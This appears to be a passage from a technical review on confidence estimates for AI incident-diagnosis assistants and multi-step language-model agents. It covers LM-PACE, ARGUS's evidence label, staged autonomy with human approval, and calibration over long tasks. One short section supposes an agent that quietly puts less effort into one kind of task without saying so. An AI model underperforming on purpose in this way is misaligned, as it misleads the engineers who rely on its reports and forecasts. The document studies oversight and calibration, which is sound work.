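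In the vehicle task, which also had a time limit, people accepted more of both correct and wrong advice when confidence was high. This probably applies to operators too, and Spain and Bliss found a similar pattern with a different task. The lack of any gain in accuracy is harder to generalise because it depends on how well people can check the advice themselves. Operators under pressure may check less than the students did, which would make accurate confidence more valuable and false confidence more harmful.

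Results from volunteers on simple or unhurried tasks need more caution. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could follow links and search the web before deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. This suits a study of how people verify information, but an operator with seconds to act has no time to do it. The card game shows that alignment can matter, but it doesn't show how much alignment would matter to a trained pilot.

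The reversals in the icing experiment should carry over best to work where people soon see the effect of an action and can undo it. A pilot can tell within seconds whether a recovery is working, but the operator interviewed at Duisburg may wait three hours for workers to reach a train, and by then it may be too late to try anything else.

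## Cloud incident assistants and their confidence labels

When a cloud service fails, an alarm alerts the on-call engineer, who has to find the cause and restore the service. Many companies now have a language model investigate first and post a diagnosis with a proposed fix. The proposed fix is the adaptation, and the engineer's own investigation is the fallback. The engineer has more time to respond than a pilot with ice on the tailplane, but following a wrong diagnosis can prolong the outage.

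A fix can also appear to work without removing the cause. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment program whose new release never clears old data from memory. As memory fills up, payments slow down, and the checkout program makes things worse by retrying them. Restarting the payment program helps for a while, but only going back to the previous release removes the cause. The engineer therefore has to judge whether the diagnosis is right and, separately, whether the fix will work.

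### How LM-PACE scores a diagnosis

Researchers working with Microsoft wanted to give engineers a confidence estimate for each diagnosis. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, the best model they tested, identified the right cause in 43.4% of incidents, compared with 22–31% for the older models. Many wrong diagnoses looked plausible. In one incident, machines became unreachable after an attempted operating system upgrade. The model's diagnosis was outdated firmware, but the real cause was an error in the code that assigns numbers to processors.

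The method, called LM-PACE, needs only the text of the diagnosis, so it also works for models whose developers do not disclose internal probabilities. It has four steps:

1. A search program finds past incidents with similar descriptions, about 15 on average, along with their known causes.
2. GPT-4 reads these and the new incident, writes several analyses, and answers yes or no to whether it has enough evidence to work out the cause. The share of yes answers is the evidence score.
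3. GPT-4 then analyses the proposed cause and rates it for truth, support from the past incidents and useful detail. The average rating is the cause score.
4. A formula combines the two scores, and cutoffs assign the result to a confidence band. The researchers chose the cutoffs on 2,000 incidents so that the share of correct diagnoses in each band matched its confidence as closely as possible.

Suppose GPT-4 answers yes 18 times out of 20 and rates the proposed cause 8 out of 10 on average. If diagnoses with similar scores were right 65% of the time in the 2,000 incidents, this one belongs in a band around 65% rather than at 80%. With only four yes answers, the same rating might belong in a much lower band. The evidence score matters because GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low when the past incidents gave it little information.

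### What the calibration figures cover

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 other incidents. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4's diagnoses.

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| Cause score converted directly to a percentage | 0.261 |
| Cause score with fitted cutoffs | 0.157 |
| Both scores with evenly spaced cutoffs | 0.118 |
| Both scores with fitted cutoffs (LM-PACE) | 0.082 |

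The full method's error is 31% of the error from direct rating. *LM-PACE* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, reports the same 31% for a dataset of more than 100,000 Microsoft incidents. About 98,000 of those incidents served only as the library of past cases. For four other combinations of model and background information, the ECE was between 0.053 and 0.084, compared with at least 0.327 for direct rating.

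A constant confidence of 43% would also have had an ECE near zero, so a check by human raters is more informative. The raters compared the diagnoses in the 80–100% band with the actual causes and judged 86% to be clearly or very similar, about twice GPT-4's overall rate of correct diagnoses. The two rates come from different raters, but the gap is large enough to suggest that high-confidence diagnoses are better. Nobody checked the lower bands this way, so it is unclear how many correct diagnoses an engineer would miss by ignoring those bands.

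Everywhere else, the researchers used GPT-4 to judge which diagnoses were correct, because human labelling was too expensive. GPT-4 rated each diagnosis's similarity to the recorded cause from 1 to 3, and the researchers averaged 512 such ratings. An average of 2.3 or more counted as correct, the cutoff that agreed best with human labels on a separate sample. In the main test, GPT-4 therefore wrote the diagnosis, estimated the confidence and marked the answer. The ECE would not reveal a bias towards fluent but vague explanations if GPT-4 had it in all three roles.

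Similarity to the recorded cause is also a loose test of a diagnosis. Engineers often describe causes in the form "A due to B", where A is the observed problem and B is what went wrong. An engineer who has to change a setting needs to know B, but *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that language models tend to repeat A, which already appears in the incident report, and miss B. In one case, a model correctly placed the trouble in file uploads but blamed a generic backend problem, when someone had changed the configuration of a load balancer. The paper criticises scores that count shared words, and GPT-4's ratings should be less misleading than those.

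### A label computed from tool calls

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant that does not use the model's opinion to set its confidence. ARGUS diagnoses incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. When an alarm appears in the team's chat channel, ARGUS looks for runbooks (written procedures for known problems), similar past incidents, and notes on the affected part of the system. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then investigates with tools that can read logs, measurements and settings but cannot change anything. If the model tries to finish without some minimum evidence, such as the logs of a program that keeps crashing, ARGUS makes it continue.

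An early version of ARGUS asked the model to rate its own confidence, but the ratings were uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario. ARGUS now computes a confidence label from the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of background sources that returned a match.

| Tool calls that succeeded | No background source | One source | Two or three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
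| None | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Some, but under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% or more, but not all | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very High |

In one test scenario, a program could not start because its settings specified a version of its container image (the packaged program) that did not exist. Both of ARGUS's tool calls succeeded and all three background sources contained a match, so the confidence label was Very High.

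In another scenario, a machine stopped reporting to the rest of the system. ARGUS made 11 calls but lacked permission for four. The success rate was 7/11, or 64%, and all three background sources returned a match, so the label was High. If one more call had failed, the rate would have been 55% and the label Medium.

### Ten injected faults

ARGUS named the right cause for all ten faults introduced into a test system, with one run per fault. This is a good result, but a system that is right only 74% of the time would also get ten out of ten in about one such test in twenty.

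Two raters then scored each report on whether it named the exact fault, whether evidence supported every claim about the cause, and whether an engineer could carry out the fixes as written. A practising on-call engineer settled their disagreements and lowered four scores where both raters had given full marks.

| | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence | 7 | 3 | 0 |
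| Actionability | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Three reports lost marks on correctness or actionability. ARGUS diagnosed the missing image correctly, but the command it recommended searched Amazon's image registry instead of Docker Hub, the registry the image came from. For a service with a high error rate, it suggested general connection checks, including one on a password store that appeared nowhere in the evidence. For a crashing program, it overlooked a reference to a configuration file, and its fix omitted the check that this file required.

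Senja and colleagues do not tabulate the label for each scenario, but their rules and tool-call counts determine it:

| Label | Scenarios | Marked down on correctness or actionability | Marked down on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| High | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Every report with a flaw in its diagnosis or fix would therefore carry the label Very High, including the one with the wrong registry. This is a calculation from the published tables, not a finding of the study, and it covers only ten cases. If the three flawed reports had been distributed at random, all three would have been among the seven labelled Very High 29% of the time. The result gives no evidence that a higher label means a better fix, but it doesn't prove that a higher label means a worse one.

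The label was better at distinguishing reports with full marks on evidence, which is what it measures (AUROC 0.76), than those with full marks on both correctness and actionability (AUROC 0.29).

### Evidence gathered and a fix that works

A tool call succeeds when the tool returns data, whether or not the data support the diagnosis. In the missing-image scenario, ARGUS read the program's settings and a list of recent events. These were enough to identify the fault, but neither call tested the recommended command.

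A fix can fail even when the diagnosis is right. Suppose 90% of diagnoses are right, 70% of the fixes for correctly diagnosed faults work, and fixes for wrong diagnoses never work. Then 63% of fixes work, and a single confidence label on the whole report hides the difference between that rate and the 90% accuracy of the diagnoses.

The label also cannot reflect evidence from systems for which ARGUS has no tool, because a missing tool causes no failed calls and so doesn't lower the label. One engineer described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly found that a program could not download its image. An automatic rule at Amazon had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to the Amazon system that would have shown this. A failed call lowers the label even when it is unimportant. When a disk was filling up, one of eight calls failed, which reduced the label from Very High to High, although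 ARGUS had already found the cause.

Collecting more evidence can reinforce a wrong diagnosis. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) tested a tool that collects observations that support a given cause. When the model was pursuing a wrong cause, it kept that cause in 83% of the calls to this tool. ARGUS's rules would count each of these calls as a success. In most of the runs that ended with the wrong fault location, the model had considered the true cause earlier but dropped it. Tools that look for evidence against the leading diagnosis might therefore help more than tools that add support.

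In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 named the right cause without gathering the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one test application and 29.4% on another. Low confidence would be reasonable in those cases, because an engineer could not tell the diagnosis from a lucky guess.

### What six engineers made of ARGUS

Senja and colleagues showed ARGUS's reports to six on-call engineers at the company where they developed it. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, and all six questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it." The rubric scores support this caution, since actionability was the only criterion that any report failed outright. The engineers may have been polite about a colleague's tool, but they still criticised its fixes and the length of its reports.

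They expected ARGUS to save 20 to 30 minutes on problems in an unfamiliar messaging system and 2 to 5 minutes on routine ones. But engineers who don't know a system are also the least able to notice a wrong diagnosis of it.

Two engineers found the label useful, while three either ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One of these three feared that a high label early in an incident would stop the team from considering other causes. Senja and colleagues attribute the split to how people interpreted the label. It describes the quality of the evidence, but the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was right. Calling it "evidence coverage" instead of "confidence" would be an easy improvement. Nobody has yet compared engineers' decisions with and without the label, as researchers did for pilots and the icing adviser.

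Several engineers proposed that gaps in the evidence could lower the label, but that nothing could raise it above what the evidence supports. The current rules allow weak evidence to raise it. If all tool calls succeed, a second matching background source raises the label from High to Very High, even though a runbook can match just because it shares keywords with the alarm. All three background sources matched in nine of the ten scenarios, so the label depended almost entirely on whether any call had failed.

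The engineers' rule would make the label more cautious, but it would not have caught the wrong registry, because no call failed in that scenario. ARGUS would also have to check the fix, for example by confirming that the registry in the command holds the program's images. A separate label for the fix could start low and rise only after such a check. Senja and colleagues plan to base fixes on facts verified in the running system.

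### Evidence that engineers can check

Huawei's assistant gives engineers the evidence behind each diagnosis. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it first compares the log entries of failed and successful operations. It flags any value that appears in more than 1% of the failures and is over three times as common there as among the successes. In one incident, one version of the client program accounted for 26.5% of the failures and none of the successes. A language model then receives these figures and writes a ranked list of possible causes.

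The system was run ten times on each of 11 past incidents, and the right cause was among its first three in over 90% of runs. Operators repeatedly named the displayed log entries and statistics as a reason for using it. This is evidence about adoption, not about whether operators made better decisions. Still, an engineer can check the logs to verify a figure such as 26.5% versus zero, while ARGUS's label offers no comparable way to check the cause.

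An assistant can also decline to settle on a diagnosis. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each possible cause into smaller claims and has language models judge whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The system ranks causes by support minus contradiction, a score the researchers say is not a probability. An investigation can end as resolved, provisionally resolved, stalled or in need of more evidence. If it stalls, the engineer still receives the leading cause, the alternatives, the conflicts and suggestions for what to check next.

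On 66 real incidents, the system's final answers scored 57.7 for quality, compared with 51.0 for a version without this record of claims and evidence. The system marked 61 of the 66 incidents as resolved. It seldom used the option to leave a case open, so the test provides little evidence of how well that option works.

### Time saved by deployed assistants

Usage figures for deployed assistants are impressive, but they don't measure accuracy. At Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, engineers and developers run more than 60,000 diagnoses a day on the platform described in *OpenDerisk* (2025). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that its assistant diagnosed 86% of tickets across nine teams and that the average time to resolve an incident fell by 33%. The 86% includes every ticket that received a diagnosis, whether right or wrong.

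A smaller study at the same company shows why changes in resolution time are hard to interpret. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) followed eight engineers and 232 incident tickets for 17 weeks. An assistant posted a first assessment, typically within 36 seconds, and the engineers made the decisions. The average time to resolve an automatic alarm fell from about 13 days in week 3 to less than a day in week 8, then rose again, to nearly nine days in one later week. The averages for the study's two phases, calculated from the weekly figures, were 4.2 and 4.7 days. The study had no comparison group, and D'Antonio and Xie say they would need much more time to determine the effect.

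In the second phase, the assistant also compared its first assessment with the eventual solution and suggested runbook additions, which engineers reviewed. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, but with a label like ARGUS's, a larger collection of runbooks would produce more matches and could raise the label even if the diagnoses were no better.

Google has stronger evidence. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues report that showing an AI-written hypothesis with steps for verifying it reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10% in controlled comparisons. Humans still chose and carried out the fix, so the result concerns only diagnosis.

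### Extending authority in stages

None of the six engineers wanted ARGUS to act with full autonomy. They suggested it first run only commands from an approved list. Later it might make changes that can restrict access but never widen it, and carry out other fixes after a human approves them. At each stage, it would be given more authority only after a record of correct results.

Google uses a similar progression, with five levels from fully manual to fully autonomous. Its incident agent, AI Operator, needs human approval for critical operations but can fix minor incidents by itself. The agent must show a high success rate on a particular kind of incident before it may act alone. In these evaluations, a fix counts as correct only if it matches the right one in every detail, such as the exact program and version. Advice to "roll back" without those details would fail, as would a command for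 the wrong registry.

A separate program checks each action before AI Operator can execute it. It simulates the change, confirms that the action concerns an open incident, and looks for conflicting actions. If the risk is unusually high, it withdraws the agent's permission to act alone and asks an engineer. For example, diverting traffic from a group of servers may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at peak demand. The agent's permission to act alone therefore depends on the possible harm as well as past accuracy, which ARGUS's label does not take into account.

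A team needs 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a type of fix works more than 95% of the time, and 299 to show with the same confidence that it works more than 99% of the time. D'Antonio and Xie's team received 232 tickets of every kind in 17 weeks, so a team of that size could use success records to justify automation only for its most common problems.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, a commercial assistant, has more authority by default. According to Microsoft's documentation, a new incident response plan starts in autonomous mode, in which the agent acts without approval. Customers can choose a review mode instead. In one of Microsoft's examples of review mode, a service is using 94% of its memory. The agent recommends a restart and lists as evidence that memory use has been climbing, that nobody has recently installed a new version, and that a restart solved a similar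 problem before. The engineer clicks "Approve" or "Deny". After the restart, memory use is 42%.

The evidence makes a restart reasonable, but it would look the same if the program never cleared its memory, as in Zhao and colleagues' example. A check a few minutes after the restart would show success, but memory would then fill up again. To assess such fixes, a team should also count how often the same alarm returns.

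Zhao and colleagues reviewed 22 incident systems built on language models and found that 14 only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within strict limits. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in production.

Human approval is not a complete safeguard either. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, warns that engineers may approve fixes routinely when they are tired, short of time or faced with many uninformative requests. It recommends showing them the scope of the change, any failed checks and the conditions for undoing it. It also recommends keeping separate counts of how often engineers accept, modify, reject and override proposals. The survey found no study devoted mainly to how people work with such an agent over a long period, so nobody knows how carefully engineers read requests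 after they have seen many of them.

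## Language-model agents on tasks of many steps

The incident assistants in the previous section mostly investigate a fault and leave the fix to an engineer. Other language-model agents carry out a whole task, such as moving the ticket shop's customer records to a new database. They may take 50 steps before anyone can tell whether the task has succeeded. Each change of plan is an adaptation, and the fallback is to stop or hand the task to someone else.

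Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that misjudged confidence does more damage in tasks of many steps than in single answers, because each decision affects what the agent sees next and whether it can still recover. An overconfident agent may rely on its memory when it should look something up, and an underconfident one wastes time on needless tool calls.

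### Where an agent's confidence comes from

Engineers can obtain a confidence estimate from an agent in five main ways:

| Method | What it needs | Cost at each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The agent's text | About one extra line | Often too high |
| Agreement among samples | The agent's text | Several full answers | Misses errors the model makes every time |
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | Almost nothing | Depend on wording and length |
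| Internal-state probe | The model's internal values | Almost nothing | May not work on new kinds of task |
| Trained predictor | Past runs with known results | One run of a small model | Needs records of similar tasks |

Stated confidence is the easiest kind to add because the agent only has to write a percentage next to each action. But models tend to give high, round numbers, and training on human preferences can make the models more overconfident, according to Lin and colleagues. The percentage can also change with the wording of the request.

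Sampling estimates confidence by having the model answer the same question several times and measuring the share of answers that agree. Ten samples at each of 50 steps would take 500 answers. The software also has to compare meanings, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Comparing actions is harder, because two differently worded database queries may return the same rows, and the same query may return different rows an hour later. Often a whole run can't be repeated, for instance when the agent sends emails to customers.

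A language model writes text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. KnowNo used these probabilities to score its lettered options. Another method shows the model its own answer and measures the probability that the next word is "True". Both methods require little computation, but many commercial providers don't disclose the probabilities.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal values to estimate whether the model's output is correct. These values can contain signs of an error before it appears in the text. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can also estimate whether an agent's actions are correct.

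A separate predictor can instead learn from complete runs. Vasudev and colleagues tested a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters as a failure predictor. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the same settings had a slightly lower AUROC (0.905 versus 0.936). They attribute this to a lack of variety in the training data, which covered only 158 tasks.

### Why step confidence does not add up to task confidence

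Most of these methods give a confidence for one step. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show why multiplying the step confidences to get one for the whole task can fail, even if every step confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Multiplying the calibrated confidences for each step can give the wrong probability of completing a task, because the steps' results may depend on each other. For example, if a single fair coin decides the results of both steps in a two-step task, each step succeeds half the time, so 50% is a calibrated confidence for each and the product is 25%. But if both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds.

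The same thing can happen with real steps. Two steps that use the same password will work or fail together. If one step needs a file locked and the other needs it unlocked, they can't both work unless something changes the lock in between.

For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*, the probability that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

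In the coin example this is 1/4 + *ρ*/4, which gives 1/2 for a correlation of 1 and 0 for a correlation of −1. With more than two steps, the correlations between all pairs do not determine the probability that all of them succeed. An engineer can safely multiply the probabilities that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If each of these is 99%, the probability that every step succeeds is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100.

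Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, the simulated household that Vasudev and colleagues also used, in which an agent finds and moves objects by typing commands. A step counts as correct if it doesn't lengthen the shortest remaining plan, which a planning program computes from any situation. For one agent, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance that all of them were correct, but they were all correct in 62% of runs. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The products were too low because correct steps tended to occur in the same runs.

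Overconfidence, by contrast, makes the product of the stated step confidences too high. If an agent states 90% for steps that succeed 75% of the time, the error for one step is 15 percentage points. Over four independent steps, the product is 66% but the true chance of success is 32%, an error of 34 points. In a test with chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for whole chains.

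### Errors that an agent can repair

All of these products assume that one failed step ruins the task, but many agents can notice a failure and try again. An agent with ten independent steps that each work 90% of the time would finish 35% of its tasks if every failure were final. If it noticed each failure and could retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, it would finish 90%.

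One method that Lin and colleagues review represents the agent as a Markov chain, like the sensor network in the section on model checking. To take an invented example, suppose an agent that is on track finishes at the next step with probability 0.3, goes off track with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays on track. Once off track, it gets back with probability 0.2, fails for good with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays off track. If *r* is the chance of eventual success from on track and *s* the chance from off track, then

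*r* = 0.3 + 0.1*s* + 0.6*r*

*s* = 0.2*r* + 0.6*s*.

The solution is *r* = 0.86 and *s* = 0.43. If the agent could never recover from an error, *r* would be 0.75 and *s* would be 0. The chance of making an error is the same in both cases, so a confidence estimate for only the next step cannot distinguish them.

Repairs use up steps, however. In ALFWorld, the two agents that Lin and colleagues tested had a limit of 50 steps. After a first error, they got back to where they had been before it in 60% and 63% of runs, but completed the task in only 10% and 8%. The published figures imply that they completed the task in about 78% and 71% of runs that had no error. Harder tasks probably account for part of this difference, since they cause more errors and are less likely to be completed anyway. At the step with the first error, both agents stated an average confidence of about 85% in what they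 were doing.

### Stated confidence over 50 steps

Lin and colleagues also had agents state at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed, so that nothing had to be multiplied. They compared each estimate with the final result. Two models answered 300 questions that required several searches, with a limit of six steps. Two smaller models ran 512 and 416 episodes of ALFWorld. The gaps in the table are stated confidence minus actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

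| Model and task | Tasks completed | Early gap | Late gap | ECE over all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 | 0.209 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 | 0.650 |

All four models were badly overconfident late in a task, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Part of the reason is that successful runs finish early, so most of the runs still going are failures, and the models' confidence doesn't account for this. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B took 16 steps on average on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest it took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

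An average over all checkpoints can completely hide miscalibration. For example, an agent might always state 60% confidence that its run will succeed. Suppose 80 of 100 early checkpoints and 10 of 50 late checkpoints belong to successful runs. Overall, that is 90 of 150, or 60%, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated, but its confidence was 20 points too low at the early checkpoints and 40 points too high at the late ones.

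Similarly, the gap for Qwen2.5-32B rose steadily from −17 points at the first step to +32 at the sixth. A standard correction, fitted to all steps together, reduced the ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly changed the gaps at late steps. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap separately for each stage of the task, with its sign and the number of cases.

They also compared stated confidence with a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone. On the questions, Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59 and the baseline 0.56, a difference too small to be conclusive. Gemini's confidence was much worse calibrated than the baseline but ranked cases significantly better, as the baseline was no better than chance for that model. In ALFWorld, the baseline was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence and 0.77 against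 0.29 for Llama's.

An AUROC of 0.29 is worse than guessing. The published gaps imply that Llama's average confidence rose from about 60% in the first ten steps to more than 80% in the last ten, while fewer and fewer of the remaining runs could still succeed. Recalibration reduced the ECE from 0.650 to almost zero, but only by changing nearly every stated confidence to about 11%. The corrected forecasts were as uninformative as those of the constant forecaster in the opening section.

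Engineers should therefore check whether an agent's stated confidence is more informative than a step counter before they use it. The long runs in this study used models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, so stronger agents may do better. However, on the short task, Gemini completed more tasks than Qwen2.5-32B but was worse calibrated, which suggests that greater ability alone does not guarantee better confidence estimates.

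### Training models to state their confidence

Hu and colleagues trace part of the overconfidence to the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. The Brier score removes the incentive to overstate confidence, because stating 90% for such a guess brings an average penalty of 0.73, compared with 0.09 for stating 10%.

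Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use a version of this score to train stated confidence. When a model is about to write its percentage, it has a probability *q*ᵢ for each number *i* from 0 to 100. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training program minimises

*q*₀(*y* − 0)² + *q*₁(*y* − 0.01)² + … + *q*₁₀₀(*y* − 1)².

Li and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. They trained three models on one set of questions and tested them on that set and four others. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen. On school maths problems, Qwen's ECE barely changed.

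A model can also be trained to state confidence that matches its own consistency. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), the main reward depends on how closely a model's stated confidence matches the agreement among its sampled answers. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 of 20 samples, a confidence of 95% is faithful in this sense, although the answer is wrong. The method also rewards accuracy and ordinary calibration, so it does not ignore such errors.

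Its new element is an extra reward for answers on which the model correctly predicts how faithful its own confidence is. This improved the results by up to 63% compared with standard reinforcement learning. An agent could then state one percentage at each step instead of drawing many samples. However, neither training method teaches an agent to predict how a long task will end, because both concern only the confidence in an answer.

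### Training on the result of the whole task

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, extends the idea to whole tasks. The agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, states at each step how likely the current attempt is to succeed. Reinforcement learning already has it try each task several times, so the results provide the labels at no extra cost. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, each step earns a reward of

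1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

High confidence at an early step of a failed attempt is therefore rewarded less, even if the step was sensible. This suits tasks that can be completed in many ways, where it is hard to judge whether a single step was right.

Hathidara first trained a confidence estimate on recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But a predictor using only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld, so much of the gain may come from recognising how far a run has got.

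The more useful test used only the first three steps of live runs in ALFWorld, where the step number gives a controller almost no information. The table compares the untrained agent with one trained only to write its confidence in the right format and four trained on outcomes.

| | Untrained | Format only | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
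| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |

Selecting the most confident early steps gained 7 to 17 percentage points, though for one of the four versions the gain could be due to chance. Selecting whole tasks produced no clear gain. When Hathidara kept the half of tasks with the highest early confidence, 35–36% of them succeeded after training, compared with 36% before. The untrained agent could already rank tasks well once it had seen the first responses from the environment.

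Training made the ranking appear earlier, raising AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. A controller could use this to hand over a doubtful task before the agent has changed anything. In ALFWorld, the agent did not get better at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which a controller would need to detect that a run was going wrong. In TextWorld, it improved at this during the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full run.

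Much of the fall in ECE came from the agent learning that most steps belong to failed attempts. Only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts, because failed attempts last much longer, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Each version had only one training run, and the study did not test what happens when a controller acts on the confidence.

### Reports that assume full effort

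A confidence estimate based on past results also depends on the agent trying as hard as it did before. Suppose an agent completes 60% of ordinary coding tasks but puts less effort into one kind of task without saying so, and completes only 40% of those. A forecast calibrated on the ordinary tasks would be 20 percentage points too high for that kind. Tests that the agent cannot alter are a better safeguard than its own report.

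### How much an intervention would help

Even when a forecast of failure is accurate, what to do about it depends on the intervention advantage from the opening section, which is the expected gain from intervening now instead of carrying on.

In this example, two agents are each moving the ticket shop's customer records, and each has an 82% chance of failing if it carries on. Agent A lacks the information to choose which of two address fields to keep, and an engineer could supply it. Agent B has overwritten the only complete copy of the records, and an engineer can do little to fix that. A successful move is worth 100 euros. Carrying on costs 25 euros, asking an engineer and then continuing costs 40, and stopping costs nothing.

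| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if it carries on | 18% | 18% |
| Chance of success if it asks | 70% | 20% |
| Expected result of carrying on | −7 euros | −7 euros |
| Expected result of asking | 30 euros | −20 euros |
| Result of stopping | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of asking | 37 euros | −13 euros |
| Advantage of stopping | 7 euros | 7 euros |

Agent A should ask and agent B should stop, but a rule that uses only the 82% forecast has to treat them alike. If the two situations are equally common, the best such rule is to always ask, which yields an average of 5 euros per task. A rule that distinguishes the two situations yields 15 euros. Better calibration cannot recover the 10-euro difference, because any correction would change both forecasts by the same amount. The same calculation works for replanning, with its own cost and chance of success.

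Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this loss in ALFWorld. Ordinary records show only the outcome of the action taken. To find the best option, they therefore replayed each run to a chosen point and tried carrying on, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. They then measured each decision rule's regret, the average shortfall from the best option.

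A rule that acted on the predicted risk of failure had a regret of 0.51. Zhang and colleagues then changed only what the model learned to predict, keeping the same input data, learning method and type of decision rule. When the model predicted the result of handing over, regret fell to 0.09. Predicting how much better handing over would be than carrying on gave 0.15, perhaps because this difference does not show whether quitting would be better than both. Predicting the results of handing over and of carrying on separately gave the lowest regret, 0.07.

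The runs with a high predicted risk of failure explain the difference. When the predicted risk was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed at every level of risk, so no threshold could separate them. In a related test, a standard correction reduced the expected calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on the score did not improve.

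The expert program in these tests could solve the tasks, which made handing over unusually valuable. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when the controller handed over a task. The rule based on failure risk handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. The trained controller's advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only available help was having the same model check its answer and try again.

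The quality of the help limits what any controller can achieve. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect prediction of failure would have raised their agents' success rates by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent mid-task has its own drawbacks.

Collecting the training data is the main practical difficulty. Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the gain with a quarter of the trial interventions, but each trial still needs a system that can return to an earlier state, such as a simulated household or a test copy of a database. A live service with real customers cannot be reset this way, so its engineers would need random trials like those suggested for the Duisburg alarms.
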